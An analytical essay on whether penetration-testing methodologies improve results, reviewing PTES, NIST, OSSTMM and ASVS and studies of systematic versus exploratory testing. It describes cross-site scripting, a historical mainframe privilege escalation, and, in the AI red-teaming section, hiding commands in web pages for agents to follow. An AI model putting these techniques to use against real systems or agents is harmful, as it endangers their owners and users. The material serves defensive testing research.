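# Do Penetration-Testing Methodologies Improve Results? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Red Teaming

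## What a testing methodology is and what better results would mean

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find and demonstrate its security flaws. Organisations hire specialist firms or use their own staff to run these tests, and the testers often follow a methodology, which is a written procedure that sets out the phases, checks or records a test must contain. This practice is based on the assumption that skilled people find more flaws, or more important ones, when they follow a procedure than when they work freely. People who publish procedures for testing AI systems now make much the same assumption.

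The idea of a fixed procedure is almost as old as penetration testing. From the late 1960s, the US Department of Defense and the National Security Agency ran "tiger teams" that tried to break into military computers. *The Evolution of Penetration Testing in the Era of AI*, by Baloyi, Letshwenyo and colleagues, reports that the teams had limited success, and that this prompted a 1972 report by J.P. Anderson with step-by-step guidelines for making them more effective. Testers still use many of Anderson's steps.

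### Penetration tests, scans and red-team exercises

A vulnerability scan is quicker and shallower than a penetration test. A scanning program probes a machine, compares the responses with the signatures of known weaknesses and lists the matches. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that scanners often report weaknesses that do not exist. Scanners also rate each weakness separately, although several low-risk weaknesses can add up to a serious one. A penetration tester then tries to exploit the suspected weakness, and a successful exploit confirms that it is real. In most penetration tests, according to the NIST guide, testers also look for flaws that give more access together than either would alone, such as one that provides a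 foothold from which the tester can find a second.

A red-team exercise tests how far a realistic adversary would get and whether the defenders would notice. Senior managers approve it, but the IT staff usually do not know it is happening. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing and say that it does not focus on identifying vulnerabilities. The team normally uses the most rudimentary weakness that lets it in and then moves on, so a short list of flaws does not mean the exercise was done poorly.

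The vocabulary is loose, though, so two reports with the same label may describe quite different work. Baloyi and colleagues note that "red teaming" was once the military and intelligence name for penetration testing. *OSSTMM 3* (2010), from the non-profit Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM), defines a red-team exercise as a test in which the tester knows the target thoroughly and the target's staff know nothing about the test. It defines a penetration test as one in which neither side has advance knowledge.

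### What the main methodologies prescribe

Researchers have written a good deal about methodologies. *Overview and open issues on penetration test* (2017), a literature survey, narrowed 1,090 papers to 54, and 15 of those mainly contributed a discussion of methodologies. A few documents come up repeatedly.

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) follows a job from the first conversation with the client to the final document. A group of practitioners began it in early 2009, after a discussion about whether penetration testing, as the industry then sold it, had much value. In PTES's *FAQ* they complain that businesses were getting low-quality work and that testers lacked guidance on what a good test needs. The standard has seven stages:

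1. Pre-engagement interactions: client and testers agree on the scope and the rules.
2. Intelligence gathering: the testers collect information about the organisation and its systems.
3. Threat modelling: they work out what an attacker would want and who might come after it.
4. Vulnerability analysis: they look for flaws.
5. Exploitation: they use the flaws to get in.
6. Post-exploitation: they establish what the access is worth and where else it leads.
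7. Reporting: they write up the whole process for the client.

The technical instructions for these stages are in a separate guide, not in *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* itself. The standard is at version 1.0. Its founders planned a second version with levels of intensity, so that a client could order anything from a basic test to a simulation of a sophisticated attacker.

The NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery and attack form a loop, because a successful attack usually reveals new parts of the network that the testers must then explore. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. Scarfone and colleagues present this as one of many acceptable groupings, and NIST endorses no single methodology. The guide dates from September 2008, and NIST's catalogue still lists that edition.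 It says that a documented, repeatable methodology provides consistency and structure, which can lower the risks of testing, and that it also speeds up handover to new staff and makes better use of limited resources, but it does not list finding more flaws as a benefit.

ISECOM's manual, the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), has a far wider scope. The current version, 3.02, came out in December 2010. It covers five "channels" through which someone might reach an asset: people, physical premises, wireless signals, telephone networks and data networks. The same 17 modules apply to every channel, and each module is divided into tasks. The manual also includes 42 rules of engagement and a numerical score, the "rav", for the exposed part of a system. A rav of 100 means that controls and exposure are perfectly balanced.

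ISECOM still leaves the searching to the tester. In its quick-start instructions, it asks testers to keep track of the targets, the parts they tested, the controls they discovered and whatever they left untested. Otherwise they may test "as you are accustomed to", so long as they can answer the questions in a standard audit report at the end. An audit can be certified even if the testers followed no part of the manual, provided the report shows what they did and did not test. Two firms could therefore search the same network in entirely different ways and both produce certified OSSTMM audits.

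The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains two documents that are easy to confuse. OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* is a catalogue of tests for web applications, covering subjects such as authentication and the handling of user input, with instructions for each test. Version 4.2 is the current numbered release, and version 5.0 is in development. OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* is a list of requirements that a secure application should meet. Testers can write tests from it, but it does not lay out the phases of an attack or the steps to take on a particular system. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* that a tester must first adapt each requirement, or "control", to the system being tested. The controls come in three levels of strictness, and each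 control corresponds to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of flaw types. The study used version 4.0.1 of the ASVS; the latest stable version in OWASP's *Releases* (2026) is 5.0.0.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires any organisation that accepts, processes or stores cardholder data to define, document and implement a penetration testing methodology (Requirement 11.4.1). The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024, according to the testing firm BreachLock. Under the wording in Cloudaware's *A penetration testing methodology is defined, documented, and implemented by the entity*, the methodology must include "industry-accepted penetration testing approaches", cover the whole perimeter around the card data, and include tests from both inside and outside the network. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is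 performed* requires internal tests under that methodology at least once every 12 months and after any significant change.

The rule does not name PTES, the OSSTMM or any other document, so the organisation chooses which methodology to use. An assessor can confirm that a methodology exists and that the testers covered the required areas, but compliance is not evidence that the methodology made them any better at finding flaws.

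### One login page, two ways of testing it

Systematic testing follows test cases written in advance, usually based on a standard. In exploratory testing, the tester designs each step during the test, using their knowledge and the results of earlier steps.

Elder and colleagues include a systematic test case that shows how specific a written methodology can be. It is based on ASVS control 2.1.7, under which an application should check passwords against a set of breached or very common ones. The test case applies this control to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, in eleven steps. The tester logs in as administrator, picks the location "Inpatient Ward", opens the account management page and adds a person called Harry Potter with the username Hedwig. The tester then enters "Passw0rd" as the password and clicks "Save". The test case also gives the expected result, which is that OpenMRS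 should reject the password because it is among the 10,000 most common. If OpenMRS accepts it, the tester has found a flaw.

Anyone who can use a browser could run this test, and two people who ran it on the same installation should get the same answer. The skilled work was choosing the control, the screen and the password beforehand. Those choices also limit what the result means, because control 2.1.7 covers registration, login and password changes, while this test covers only an administrator creating an account. A tester who marked the control as complete at this point would have left the other routes untested.

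A free tester would probably begin by getting to know the system, and might then try a wrong password on an account that exists and on one that does not. If the error messages differ, an attacker can work out which usernames are real. The tester might also count how many guesses the page allows before it locks the account. The browser sends the location, "Inpatient Ward", to the server as a number, and the tester could replace that number with a fragment of script to see whether the server passes it back for a browser to run. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, and Elder and colleagues use the same substitution to illustrate how automated tools generate attacks. If the script ran, the tester might well abandon the login page and spend the rest of the session on what the script could reach.

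That could be much more serious than a weak password rule. It is also quite possible that the tester would find nothing and never think to try "Passw0rd". Unless the tester kept good notes, the client would not know which had happened.

### Four things a methodology can fix

"Methodology" covers several kinds of instruction, and a document can be strict about one and leave out the others. It can specify what testers check, as the ASVS does and as PCI DSS does for a minimum list of flaws. It can also specify the order of work, which is the main purpose of PTES and NIST's four phases.

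A methodology can also define what counts as proof. Under NIST's scheme, a match in a scanner's database is only a suspicion, and a successful exploit confirms it. In the common-password case, the expected result is the standard of proof. Finally, a methodology can set requirements for the report. PTES's founders thought a standard for testing "would be useless" without one for reporting. ISECOM requires reports to mark all unknowns and to include the security measures that worked as well as those that failed.

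These four vary independently. In the study by Elder and colleagues, students spent three hours on exploratory testing and could search however they liked, but had to write up every flaw as a test case another person could repeat. The OSSTMM permits professionals a similar arrangement.

A methodology usually combines several practices, so when testers with one get different results from testers without one, it is hard to tell which practice made the difference. If the group with the methodology submits fewer false reports, the list of checks may have helped, or the whole effect may come from a rule that testers must exploit a flaw before reporting it. In the second case, testers could drop the list and still submit fewer false reports.

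### What could count as a better result

In a hypothetical test, a web application contains 20 flaws and a tester reports 15, of which 12 prove real and distinct. A finding is one distinct, demonstrated flaw, so the tester has 12 findings. Recall is the share of the flaws present that a test finds, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of reported flaws that prove real, here 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent.

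Counting findings requires a rule for what counts as one finding. If the same programming mistake affects ten pages, one team may record one finding and another team ten. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows the total number of flaws in a real system. Researchers can plant flaws themselves, known as seeded flaws, so that they know what there is to find. They can also pool everything that all the testers found and treat the pool as the total, but the pool may be incomplete. Elder and colleagues say that additional techniques would probably find more flaws in OpenMRS, and that a report that looks false against a benchmark may describe a real flaw that the benchmark's makers missed. An incomplete pool makes recall look better than it is and can make precision look worse.

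A count of flaws ignores their severity, meaning the harm each could do. Severity ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Scarfone and colleagues describe a file server that a scanner might rate as a moderate risk because it would send any passwords unencrypted. If the server is public and uses no passwords, the actual risk might be considerably lower. Scanners also use different scales; one may have three levels and another five.

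Coverage is the share of flaw types, system parts or risk categories that a test examines. A test can have full coverage and no findings, which may mean that the system is sound or that the tester missed its flaws. Findings per hour measures efficiency, and it depends heavily on whether preparation time is counted. Systematic testers spend time writing their test cases before they run any. Leaving out those hours makes them look more efficient than they were on a first test, though it may be fair on a fifth test that reuses the same cases.

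Agreement between testers is the extent to which different people, given the same target and the same amount of time, report the same flaws. The tester effect is the difference in results that comes from who does the testing. A buyer would like this effect to be small, but a methodology could shrink it by leading all testers to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

Better results can also mean results that are more useful to the client, which may have little to do with the search. A client might want instructions for repairs, a comparison with last year or a document for an assessor. Scarfone and colleagues recommend analysing root causes after the test, because the real weakness may lie in how the organisation works. One finding with its cause explained could be more useful to a client than a dozen findings without explanations.

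A method can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others, usually because time is limited. A tester with 40 hours and a list of 200 checks that take 12 minutes each will achieve excellent coverage but have no time for anything else. If the worst flaw in the system is a chain of three minor ones that takes two days to piece together, this tester will miss it. A tester free to choose what to test might find it, but would leave half the application untested. Similarly, requiring testers to exploit every flaw before they report it raises precision but lowers recall, because some real flaws are too slow or too dangerous to exploit. In practice, Elder and colleagues found the most flaws with tools that scan source code, but the flaws they found through exploratory testing were more severe.

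A claim that a methodology "works" needs a specific outcome and evidence. Validation here means evidence, beyond its creators' opinion or a demonstration, that using a method produces the results claimed for it. PTES's founders describe its core elements as "road tested" in the industry for over a year. ISECOM mentions reports that its methodology reduces testing and reporting time. Both statements may be true, but neither comes with a comparison group or a measured result, so neither amounts to validation.

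### AI red teaming

AI red teaming is the deliberate probing of an AI model or product for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. A red team might try to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, or hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows it. A process framework is a named procedure for running such an exercise from scoping to report, much as PTES is for a penetration test. The outcomes used to judge penetration tests also apply to red teaming, with the addition of attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the team is looking for. Red teams often report this rate because a language model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. It is a poor substitute for a count of distinct findings, because a team can reach a high rate by exploiting a single weakness repeatedly.

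## The arguments for and against a fixed procedure

Most writing about testing methodologies offers arguments but little measurement. Bakker (2018), in *OSSUM*, reports that only two of ten methodologies for assessing an organisation's security had any validation in practice. The arguments are still useful because they lead to different predictions about what testers will find.

### Why a procedure might help

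Textbooks often recommend a methodology as protection against the tester's own habits. Albrecht and Jensen (2020) quote several in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*. Duffy warns that testers can get tunnel vision when the standard exploits fail, and promises that sticking to a methodology will prevent it. Stuttard and Pinto, in a handbook on web applications, are more careful, saying that following all their steps will not guarantee finding every vulnerability but will give good assurance that the tester has probed every necessary part of the application.

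Experts also take shortcuts. Pete Herzog, who founded ISECOM and wrote the OSSTMM, gives an example in the podcast *We think we know hackers thrive on deep environment knowledge*. A computer has 65,535 UDP ports, which are numbered channels for one kind of network traffic. It may send only one reply a second, so testing every port takes about 18 hours. An experienced tester may try only the first 3,000 ports and a few others known to matter, and would miss a vulnerable service on port 40,000. Herzog suggests letting a scanner do the dull work while the testers do something else. A written rule to test every port would also prevent such misses, but the example does not show that the skipped ports contain enough flaws to justify 18 hours of testing.

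A procedure may also let less experienced people do passable work. Whittaker, in *Penetration Testing*, a column written at Microsoft, argued that security testing was too important to leave to "a small group of virtuosos" and had to be teachable and repeatable. He told testers to start by listing every interface through which data enters the program, then to look at what its error messages reveal, and to write down what a successful attack would look like. In Black Hills Information Security's *Intro to Desktop Application Testing Methodology*, a tester assigned a desktop application for the first time describes fearing that a week in front of a debugger would produce nothing. The tester needed a short OWASP checklist only as a starting point, and then built a personal methodology. This tester already had experience with networks and web applications, so the story is about an expert testing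 an unfamiliar kind of program.

The other main benefit of a fixed procedure is that it could make tests comparable, even if it finds no more flaws. De Winter's *Methodology for Information Security Examination with Audit Value (MIAUW)*, a recent Dutch methodology, requires evidence such as screenshots and logs for each step. An auditor can then review a test without repeating it, and the client can compare the same system at two dates. If two testers run different checks, a shorter list of flaws in the second year may mean only that the second tester looked elsewhere. SC Media's *Standardizing Penetration Testing* also criticizes testing for often depending on one person's experience and intuition.

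### Why it might get in the way

Geer and Harthorne (2002) argued that penetration testing is an art and not a science. To show that a system is secure, a tester would have to list every possible flaw and rule out each one. Nobody can complete that list, because new technology keeps adding to it.

This is a good argument against treating a completed checklist as proof of security, but a much weaker one against using a checklist, because even an incomplete list may include more than the tester would remember. Spring, Moore and Pym's *Practicing a Science of Security* responds to the broader complaint that security cannot be scientific, arguing that many versions of this complaint assume a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. Researchers can also compare two ways of testing without knowing every flaw in the target.

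Albrecht and Jensen raise the more practical objection that testers who choose their steps before examining the target may choose the wrong ones. For example, if a methodology does not cover IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, testers will miss attacks over IPv6 unless they depart from the methodology. Albrecht and Jensen accept that methodologies are often useful anyway, because most targets are similar.

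Some flaws are very hard to list in advance. Slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) describe a class exercise on the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system for IBM mainframes. When a program requested a service, it gave the system a list of addresses where the results should go. The system checked that every address was in the user's own memory. The students realised that an address could point back into the list. They asked the system to read a line of input and store the line's number in the slot that held the address for the line's length. The number replaced that address after the check, so the system wrote the length to a protected location the students had chosen. They could then raise their own privileges and, eventually, alter anything in memory.

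A general checklist is unlikely to have included that test before someone studied how this system passed addresses around. But the students were following a procedure, the flaw hypothesis methodology. In it, testers gather information, propose possible flaws, test them, and use each confirmed flaw to look for others like it. Weissman, who developed the method, wanted a written test plan with a goal and limits (*Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, 1995). Weissman also pointed out that nobody writes specifications for flaws, so testers have to invent their own. The objection about fixing the questions too early therefore applies far more to lists of checks than to procedures that fix only the order of work.

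Because of this openness, the results depend on the people. Weissman says that a test is only as thorough as the team's talent, knowledge, skill and diligence allow, and according to the UC Davis slides, the method gives no systematic way to examine a system. The slides also criticise the more detailed methodologies. They fault PTES and the OSSTMM for putting too little emphasis on generalising from one flaw to others, and they call the NIST guide quite generic, though they praise its loop between discovery and attack.

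Detailed instructions may not remove the need for skill either. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Science isn't about Checklists* (2008) quotes Chris Eng, a tester whose client insisted that a checklist could replace intuition. Eng says the client's rigid process for testing web applications was highly inefficient and still relied on a few bright people. Eng sold expert testing, so he is not a neutral source. But Wepfer and Herzog (2015), who had an interest in promoting the OSSTMM, also say that a compliant test relies on the tester's in-depth knowledge and experience.

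Finally, a fixed procedure can give testers an incentive to complete every check, so they may drop a promising lead to finish the rest. Albrecht and Jensen mention security testing's reputation as a "tickbox exercise", which they describe as counting instead of understanding. They do not measure how often testers abandon a lead to finish a list.

### Albrecht and Jensen's critique of the OSSTMM

Albrecht and Jensen mainly criticize the rav, the OSSTMM's security score. They cite a 2015 survey in which 10 of 32 testing firms said the manual had influenced their methodology, so its ideas matter beyond ISECOM.

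The tester builds the score from three sets of counts:

- **Porosity** is the number of openings in the system. It adds together visible targets, points of access and "trusts", which are interactions between targets inside the system. A server with ports 22, 80 and 443 open has an access count of three.
- **Controls** are protections, in ten classes such as authentication, confidentiality and alarm. Each control counts as a tenth of an opening, because the manual treats an opening with all ten as closed.
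- **Limitations** are flaws in the protections, in five classes that include vulnerabilities and weaknesses. Their weights depend on the porosity and on which controls are missing.

The formula starts at 100, adds a term for controls, subtracts terms for porosity and limitations, and includes further terms that multiply these together. The porosity term is log²(1 + 100 × porosity), and Albrecht and Jensen say that the manual gives no reason for using that function. They work through a toy case with one visible machine, one open port and one login requirement, and get a score of about −12. They say the sentence "telnet is open" contains more information than whatever number the OSSTMM assigns to it.

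Their deeper objection is that security has no single scale. They ask whether a computer with a flaw that an attacker can exploit only in person is more or less secure than a server that a botnet could knock offline. The answer depends on what the owner is protecting and from whom. Adding up controls has the same problem. A log file records an intrusion afterwards, while a login requirement may prevent it, so counting each as a tenth of an opening is arbitrary. Even if all ten controls together close an opening, each one does not necessarily close a tenth of it.

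Some of the OSSTMM's categories group different things under one word. Its "integrity" category includes encryption or a file hash for data and the separation of duties for staff. Albrecht and Jensen point out that the data controls should protect an honest sender's message from tampering, whereas the staff control guards against a dishonest sender. They find the same confusion in "trust", which the manual defines as access between targets but also describes as a human decision. The manual's sample hiring rules express trust as a fraction. A 50-year-old applicant with one fraud conviction scores 1/32, and so does an applicant who lives in a town of 5,000 people where 156 of the company's employees live.

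The OSSTMM also leaves out threats. Herzog (2010), in *Hackers May Be Giants with Sharp Teeth*, explains that version 3 dropped risk because assessing it means guessing at threats. Albrecht and Jensen reply that without threats nobody can judge whether a control is proportionate. They think the omission matters most where the manual applies its method to people, because every employee outside the organisation's control then seems to be a weakness in its defences. One of the manual's tests involves working out what it would take to incite "fear, revolt, violence, and chaos" among staff.

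Albrecht and Jensen chose a close reading of the OSSTMM over a study of its effectiveness because they wanted to show that the manual was inadequate, though routinely cited, and that its central ideas were wrong wherever they appear. A field study could not easily show the second, because a score can agree with experts and still be meaningless. If the rav, the OSSTMM's security score, rated an unpatched Windows 7 machine as more secure than an up-to-date OpenBSD one, people would change the rav and not their opinion of the machines.

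The choice also limits the critique, which makes a strong case against comparing two systems by their ravs but gives no evidence about whether testers who use the OSSTMM find more or fewer flaws. Albrecht and Jensen concede that the manual contains sound technical advice and that, without its distinctive ideas, it might be a functional, somewhat outdated checklist.

ISECOM does not appear to have published a reply to the critique, which came out in the proceedings of a 2020 conference on security standards. It still presents the rav as a single number for comparing systems, in a text written to instruct AI models on when to recommend its products. In the *We think we know* interview, Herzog discusses plans for OSSTMM 4, which raises the number of trust properties from ten to fifteen. He also says that "context is everything" and objects to calling employees the weakest link, and both positions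 are close to Albrecht and Jensen's views.

Practitioners had disagreed about the same points before the critique. In *The OSSTMM 3*, written for the German security firm ERNW, Enno praised the manual's structure and its attempt to reduce complexity to "meaningful numbers". But Enno rejected its position on risk, arguing that risk assessment exists for situations where nobody can predict the threat. ERNW never adopted the OSSTMM and kept its own approach.

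Most of the critique does not apply to methodologies without a score. Albrecht and Jensen say that PTES and OWASP's testing guide avoid many of the problems, since they define no scores, propose no new notion of trust and do not focus on human and social aspects. PTES also has a stage for modelling threats. The problem of choosing steps before studying the target remains, especially for a catalogue of tests such as OWASP's. The objection to a single scale still applies if testers rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used severity score that Albrecht and Jensen also criticise.

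### Shared blind spots: an invented example

A methodology may improve each tester's results and still worsen a group's combined results, because testers who use the same list miss the same things. The following numbers are invented to show how this could happen.

Suppose a list covers 60 per cent of the flaws in a system. A tester who uses the list finds each listed flaw with probability 0.7 and never finds an unlisted one. A tester who works without it finds each flaw, listed or not, with probability 0.25. On average, the first tester finds 42 per cent of the flaws (0.6 × 0.7) and the second finds 25 per cent.

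If *n* testers work independently and pool their findings, they find 0.6 × (1 − 0.3ⁿ) of the flaws when they follow the list and 1 − 0.75ⁿ when they don't.

| Number of testers | All use the list | All work freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 44% |
| 3 | 58% | 58% |
| 4 | 60% | 68% |
| 8 | 60% | 90% |

A client who pays for one test gets better results from a tester who follows the list. If the client hires a new firm every year and leaves the flaws unrepaired, testers who work without the list do better from the fourth year, because those who follow it can never find more than 60 per cent of the flaws. A team of one tester who uses the list and three who don't does better still, finding about 76 per cent.

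These results depend on the generous assumptions that all flaws are equally serious, all testers have the same skill and time, and each free tester's success is independent of the others'. Free testers may have similar training and overlook the same flaws. Suppose they find half of the flaws with probability 0.5 each and never find the other half. One free tester still finds 25 per cent on average, but four together find only 47 per cent, which is less than testers using the list find.

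The assumption that list users never look beyond the list is also strong. If each of them had just over a 0.06 chance of finding an unlisted flaw, four list users would match four free testers. A methodology that reserves some time for free exploration might therefore avoid most of the problem.

### What data could check

If procedures prevent tunnel vision, testers working without one should leave whole parts of a system untested, and those parts should contain real flaws. If procedures mainly make up for missing knowledge, novices should benefit more than experts, and experts should benefit most on unfamiliar kinds of target.

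Agreement between testers is harder to interpret, because both supporters of methodologies and people worried about shared blind spots expect testers who follow the same list to report more of the same flaws. Researchers could test for blind spots by planting some flaws that the list covers and some that it doesn't. Testers using the list should find more of the listed flaws either way. The worry is justified if they also find fewer of the unlisted flaws than testers working without it, and if combining more of their reports soon stops adding new findings.

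If the objection that a methodology chooses steps too early is right, a methodology should help less on unusual systems than on common ones. If testers put finishing the procedure ahead of finding flaws, their logs should show them dropping promising leads to get through the remaining checks, and they should report fewer flaws that take several steps to exploit.

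## Side-by-side comparisons of systematic and exploratory penetration testing

Two groups of researchers have each run systematic and exploratory penetration tests on the same software and counted the flaws each method found. In the earlier study, testers with written test cases found far more flaws than testers who explored freely, but in the later study, the exploratory testers found five times as many as the systematic ones. The later group designed its study to replicate the earlier one on a newer and much larger system. Laurie Williams, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, took part in both studies.

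### Three health-record systems

Austin and Williams published the first comparison in 2011. They tested Tolven eCHR and OpenEMR, two web-based patient record systems. In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), Austin, Holmgreen and Williams added a third system, a client-server program called PatientOS. They used four techniques: systematic testing, exploratory testing, an automated tool that attacks a running application, and an automated tool that scans source code. The attack tool worked only on web applications, so they could not use it on PatientOS.

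For the systematic tests, they ran about 137 written test cases on each system. They put much less work into exploration. Elder and colleagues, who later replicated the study, give the number of people and hours:

| System | Exploratory testers | Combined hours | Exploratory findings | Correct alerts from the attack tool | Correct alerts from the source-code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 6 | 30 | 8 | 710 | 1,321 |
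| Tolven eCHR | 1 | 15 | 0 | 22 | 50 |
| PatientOS | 1 | 14 | 1 | not used | 145 |

Systematic testing did much better than exploration. According to Elder and colleagues, it found about as many flaws in Tolven and in PatientOS as the 37 their own systematic tests later found in another system, and more in OpenEMR. *Detecting the 1%* (Williams, 2020), a set of lecture slides, compares the techniques by findings per hour. Exploration produced none in Tolven, 0.07 in PatientOS and 0.40 in OpenEMR, while systematic testing produced 0.55 in two of the systems and 0.94 in the third. The 0.40 rate doesn't match the count of eight findings in 30 hours for exploration of OpenEMR, which gives 0.27 an hour, but both rates are below the systematic ones.

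Austin and colleagues also sorted the flaws into design flaws and implementation bugs. A design flaw is a problem with the software's architecture, such as a function that should require a login but does not. An implementation bug is a mistake in the code, such as a buffer overflow. Systematic testing found the most design flaws and the source-code tool found the most implementation bugs, so the researchers recommended using at least those two techniques.

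Systematic and exploratory testing did not get equal time, which weakens this apparent evidence for written test cases. At 0.55 flaws an hour, systematic testing would have taken around 65 hours to find its roughly 37 flaws in PatientOS, while the exploratory tester had 14 hours. Two of the three exploratory results also come from one person each. The exploratory tester found no flaws in Tolven in 15 hours, although the systematic tests found dozens there. Free exploration may work badly, or this tester may have been unskilled at it or unlucky.

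Part of the systematic testers' lead may also come from what their test plan emphasized. Elder and colleagues point out that 58 of the 137 test cases, or 42 per cent, concerned logging and auditing. Exploratory testers tend to ignore flaws of this kind. If a medical system fails to record who opened a patient's file, nothing on the screen looks wrong, and someone trying to break in has little reason to check. A client who cares about audit trails would count finding such flaws as a success for the written plan, but it is weaker evidence that the plan helps testers find ways in.

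### OpenMRS: 131 written tests and 62 free testers

The replication used OpenMRS, the medical records system in the earlier login example. OpenMRS has almost four million lines of code, while each of the three older systems had fewer than 500,000. Five researchers did part of the work, and students in a graduate software security course did the rest. Of the 70 students, 63 let the researchers use their data.

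For the systematic side, the students and researchers wrote test cases from Level 1 of the ASVS, OWASP's list of requirements for a secure application. They discarded 44 controls that did not apply to OpenMRS, such as one on attacks through a mail server, which OpenMRS lacked. That left 87 controls. The students wrote more than 390 test cases, but many were duplicates because the teams worked separately and tended to choose the easier security concepts. The researchers removed the duplicates and the poorly written cases, which left 86, then added 45 of their own to cover more of the standard. The final 131 test cases covered 63 of the 87 controls.

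Two people ran each test. If their results differed, a third person ran it again and the researchers used the majority result. Sixty tests failed, meaning OpenMRS did not behave as a secure system should. Several failures could have the same cause, and the researchers traced the 60 failures to 37 distinct vulnerabilities.

For the exploratory side, 62 students each spent three hours attacking OpenMRS without a test plan, recording their screens and describing what they were trying about once a minute. The assignment told them not to use their old test cases. They reported 484 vulnerabilities. One researcher reviewed them all and removed duplicates and reports that nobody could reproduce, while a second checked a random sample of 100. The researchers then dropped five more findings after comments from the OpenMRS developers and merged three others after comments from a separate team of university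 students who were helping to fix the flaws, which left 185.

One passage in the published paper gives the exploratory total as 229, but the total is 185 in the paper's tables and in the summary table of the preprint by Elder and colleagues. The published paper's average per person is also based on 185. The 229 is probably left over from an earlier count.

| Measure | Systematic | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
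| Findings | 37 | 185 |
| Findings rated "more severe" | 32 | 165 |
| Findings that no other technique made | 11 | 157 |
| OWASP Top Ten categories covered, out of 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Average findings per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The OWASP Top Ten is a regularly updated list of the most serious kinds of security risk in web applications. The study did not cover one of the ten, outdated third-party components, so the highest possible score was nine.

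The two methods differed little in the severity of what they found, with about 86 per cent of the systematic findings and 89 per cent of the exploratory ones in the more severe group. Exploratory testing found a greater number of severe flaws because it found more flaws overall.

The difference in coverage is also smaller than it looks. Systematic testing covered two categories that exploration missed: software and data integrity failures, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Its only finding in each was the same vulnerability, which the researchers had classified under two flaw types. Without that vulnerability, both methods would have covered seven categories.

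### Where the extra findings came from

More than half of the exploratory findings were of one type. The students found 100 cases of cross-site scripting, the script flaw from the login example. The written tests found two. The rest of the findings were more evenly divided:

| Type of flaw | Systematic | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2 | 100 |
| Poor checking of input | 3 | 19 |
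| Error messages that reveal too much | 2 | 18 |
| Missing or faulty permission checks | 1 | 13 |
| Logging failures | 3 | 9 |
| Weak password rules | 10 | 7 |
| Everything else | 16 | 19 |

Without cross-site scripting, exploratory testing produced 85 findings and systematic testing produced 35. Excluding the error messages as well leaves 67 and 33. The researchers rated those messages as less severe because OpenMRS's source code is public, so the messages reveal little.

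Much of the gap in cross-site scripting comes from how the course set up the written tests. In the first assignment, a team could write only one test case for each ASVS control. The researchers then added cases to reach more controls, and the final set had about two tests per control. A written test usually tries one input field on one page, so such a set will find only one or two examples of a flaw that occurs throughout the application. An exploratory tester who gets a script to run in one field can try the next field a few seconds later.

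In the flaw hypothesis methodology, described in the previous section, testers use each confirmed flaw to look for others like it. A systematic test that did this after every failure might have found many of the other 98 cases. The OpenMRS result is therefore evidence against working through a list once, but much weaker evidence against using a procedure at all.

The value of the extra cases depends on the client. A careful developer might need only two examples to see that OpenMRS does not handle scripts safely, and would then check every page. A less careful one would fix only the two fields in the report, leaving the others open to attack.

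The opposite was true of weak password rules. The systematic tests found ten such flaws, and the free testers found seven of those ten. The standard has specific requirements for passwords, and checking them one by one is dull work that suits a checklist.

Systematic testing found 37 flaws, and other techniques also found 26 of them. The published totals imply that exploratory testers found at least 17 of those 26, and automated tools could account for the rest. The exploratory testers therefore missed between 11 and 20 of the systematic findings, even though 62 people spent a combined 186 hours looking. Systematic testing missed at least 159 of the 185 exploratory findings. Each method missed many flaws that the other found, and this is the best-supported result in the study because it does not depend on which method had more hours or better testers.

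### A term of practice before the free testing

The most serious problem with the comparison is the order of the work. Free testing was the last security test of the course, and by then the students knew OpenMRS well. Each team had already written 15 test cases from the ASVS, then ten on logging and five more to cover controls the team had missed. The course was built around the ASVS, as the title of a 2021 paper by the same researchers says. The students had also practiced with automated attack tools. In one assignment, they intercepted their own input to OpenMRS and replaced it with attack strings, and ran a tool that tried many such strings, including ones for cross-site scripting.

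When the same students later found 100 cases of cross-site scripting in three-hour sessions, they were using attacks they had learned earlier in the term on a system they had already explored. They could not reuse their old test cases, but they still knew what was in them. Their logging findings may also reflect this knowledge. Exploratory testers have little reason to look at logs, yet these students found nine logging failures after an assignment that had made them find the log files and write ten tests of what OpenMRS recorded. The final systematic set had only five tests on logging, so most of that work added nothing to the systematic total, although it may well have helped the exploratory one.

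The study therefore compared a set of written tests with free testing by people who had spent months learning from such tests, not by people who had never had a procedure. The results may mean that a checklist is good training and that testers should put it aside once they have absorbed it. Or the students might have found just as much without the checklist if they had spent the same time with OpenMRS. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having half of the students explore first.

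The order also affects the findings per hour. For systematic testing, the students counted the time they spent planning, writing and running the tests, while they were still learning how OpenMRS worked. For exploratory testing, they counted only the three-hour session. The assignment also told them to pause the recording whenever they found a vulnerability, so some may have left out the time they spent writing it up. Exploratory testing does need less preparation, which is an advantage, but the rate of 2.22 findings an hour leaves out preparation that these students had already done.

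### Hours, people and counting

The totals of 37 and 185 do not come from equal amounts of work. The exploratory testers spent 186 hours. The researchers did not consider time when they compared the totals, so there is no figure for the hours spent on the 131 written tests, which several teams wrote and at least two people ran.

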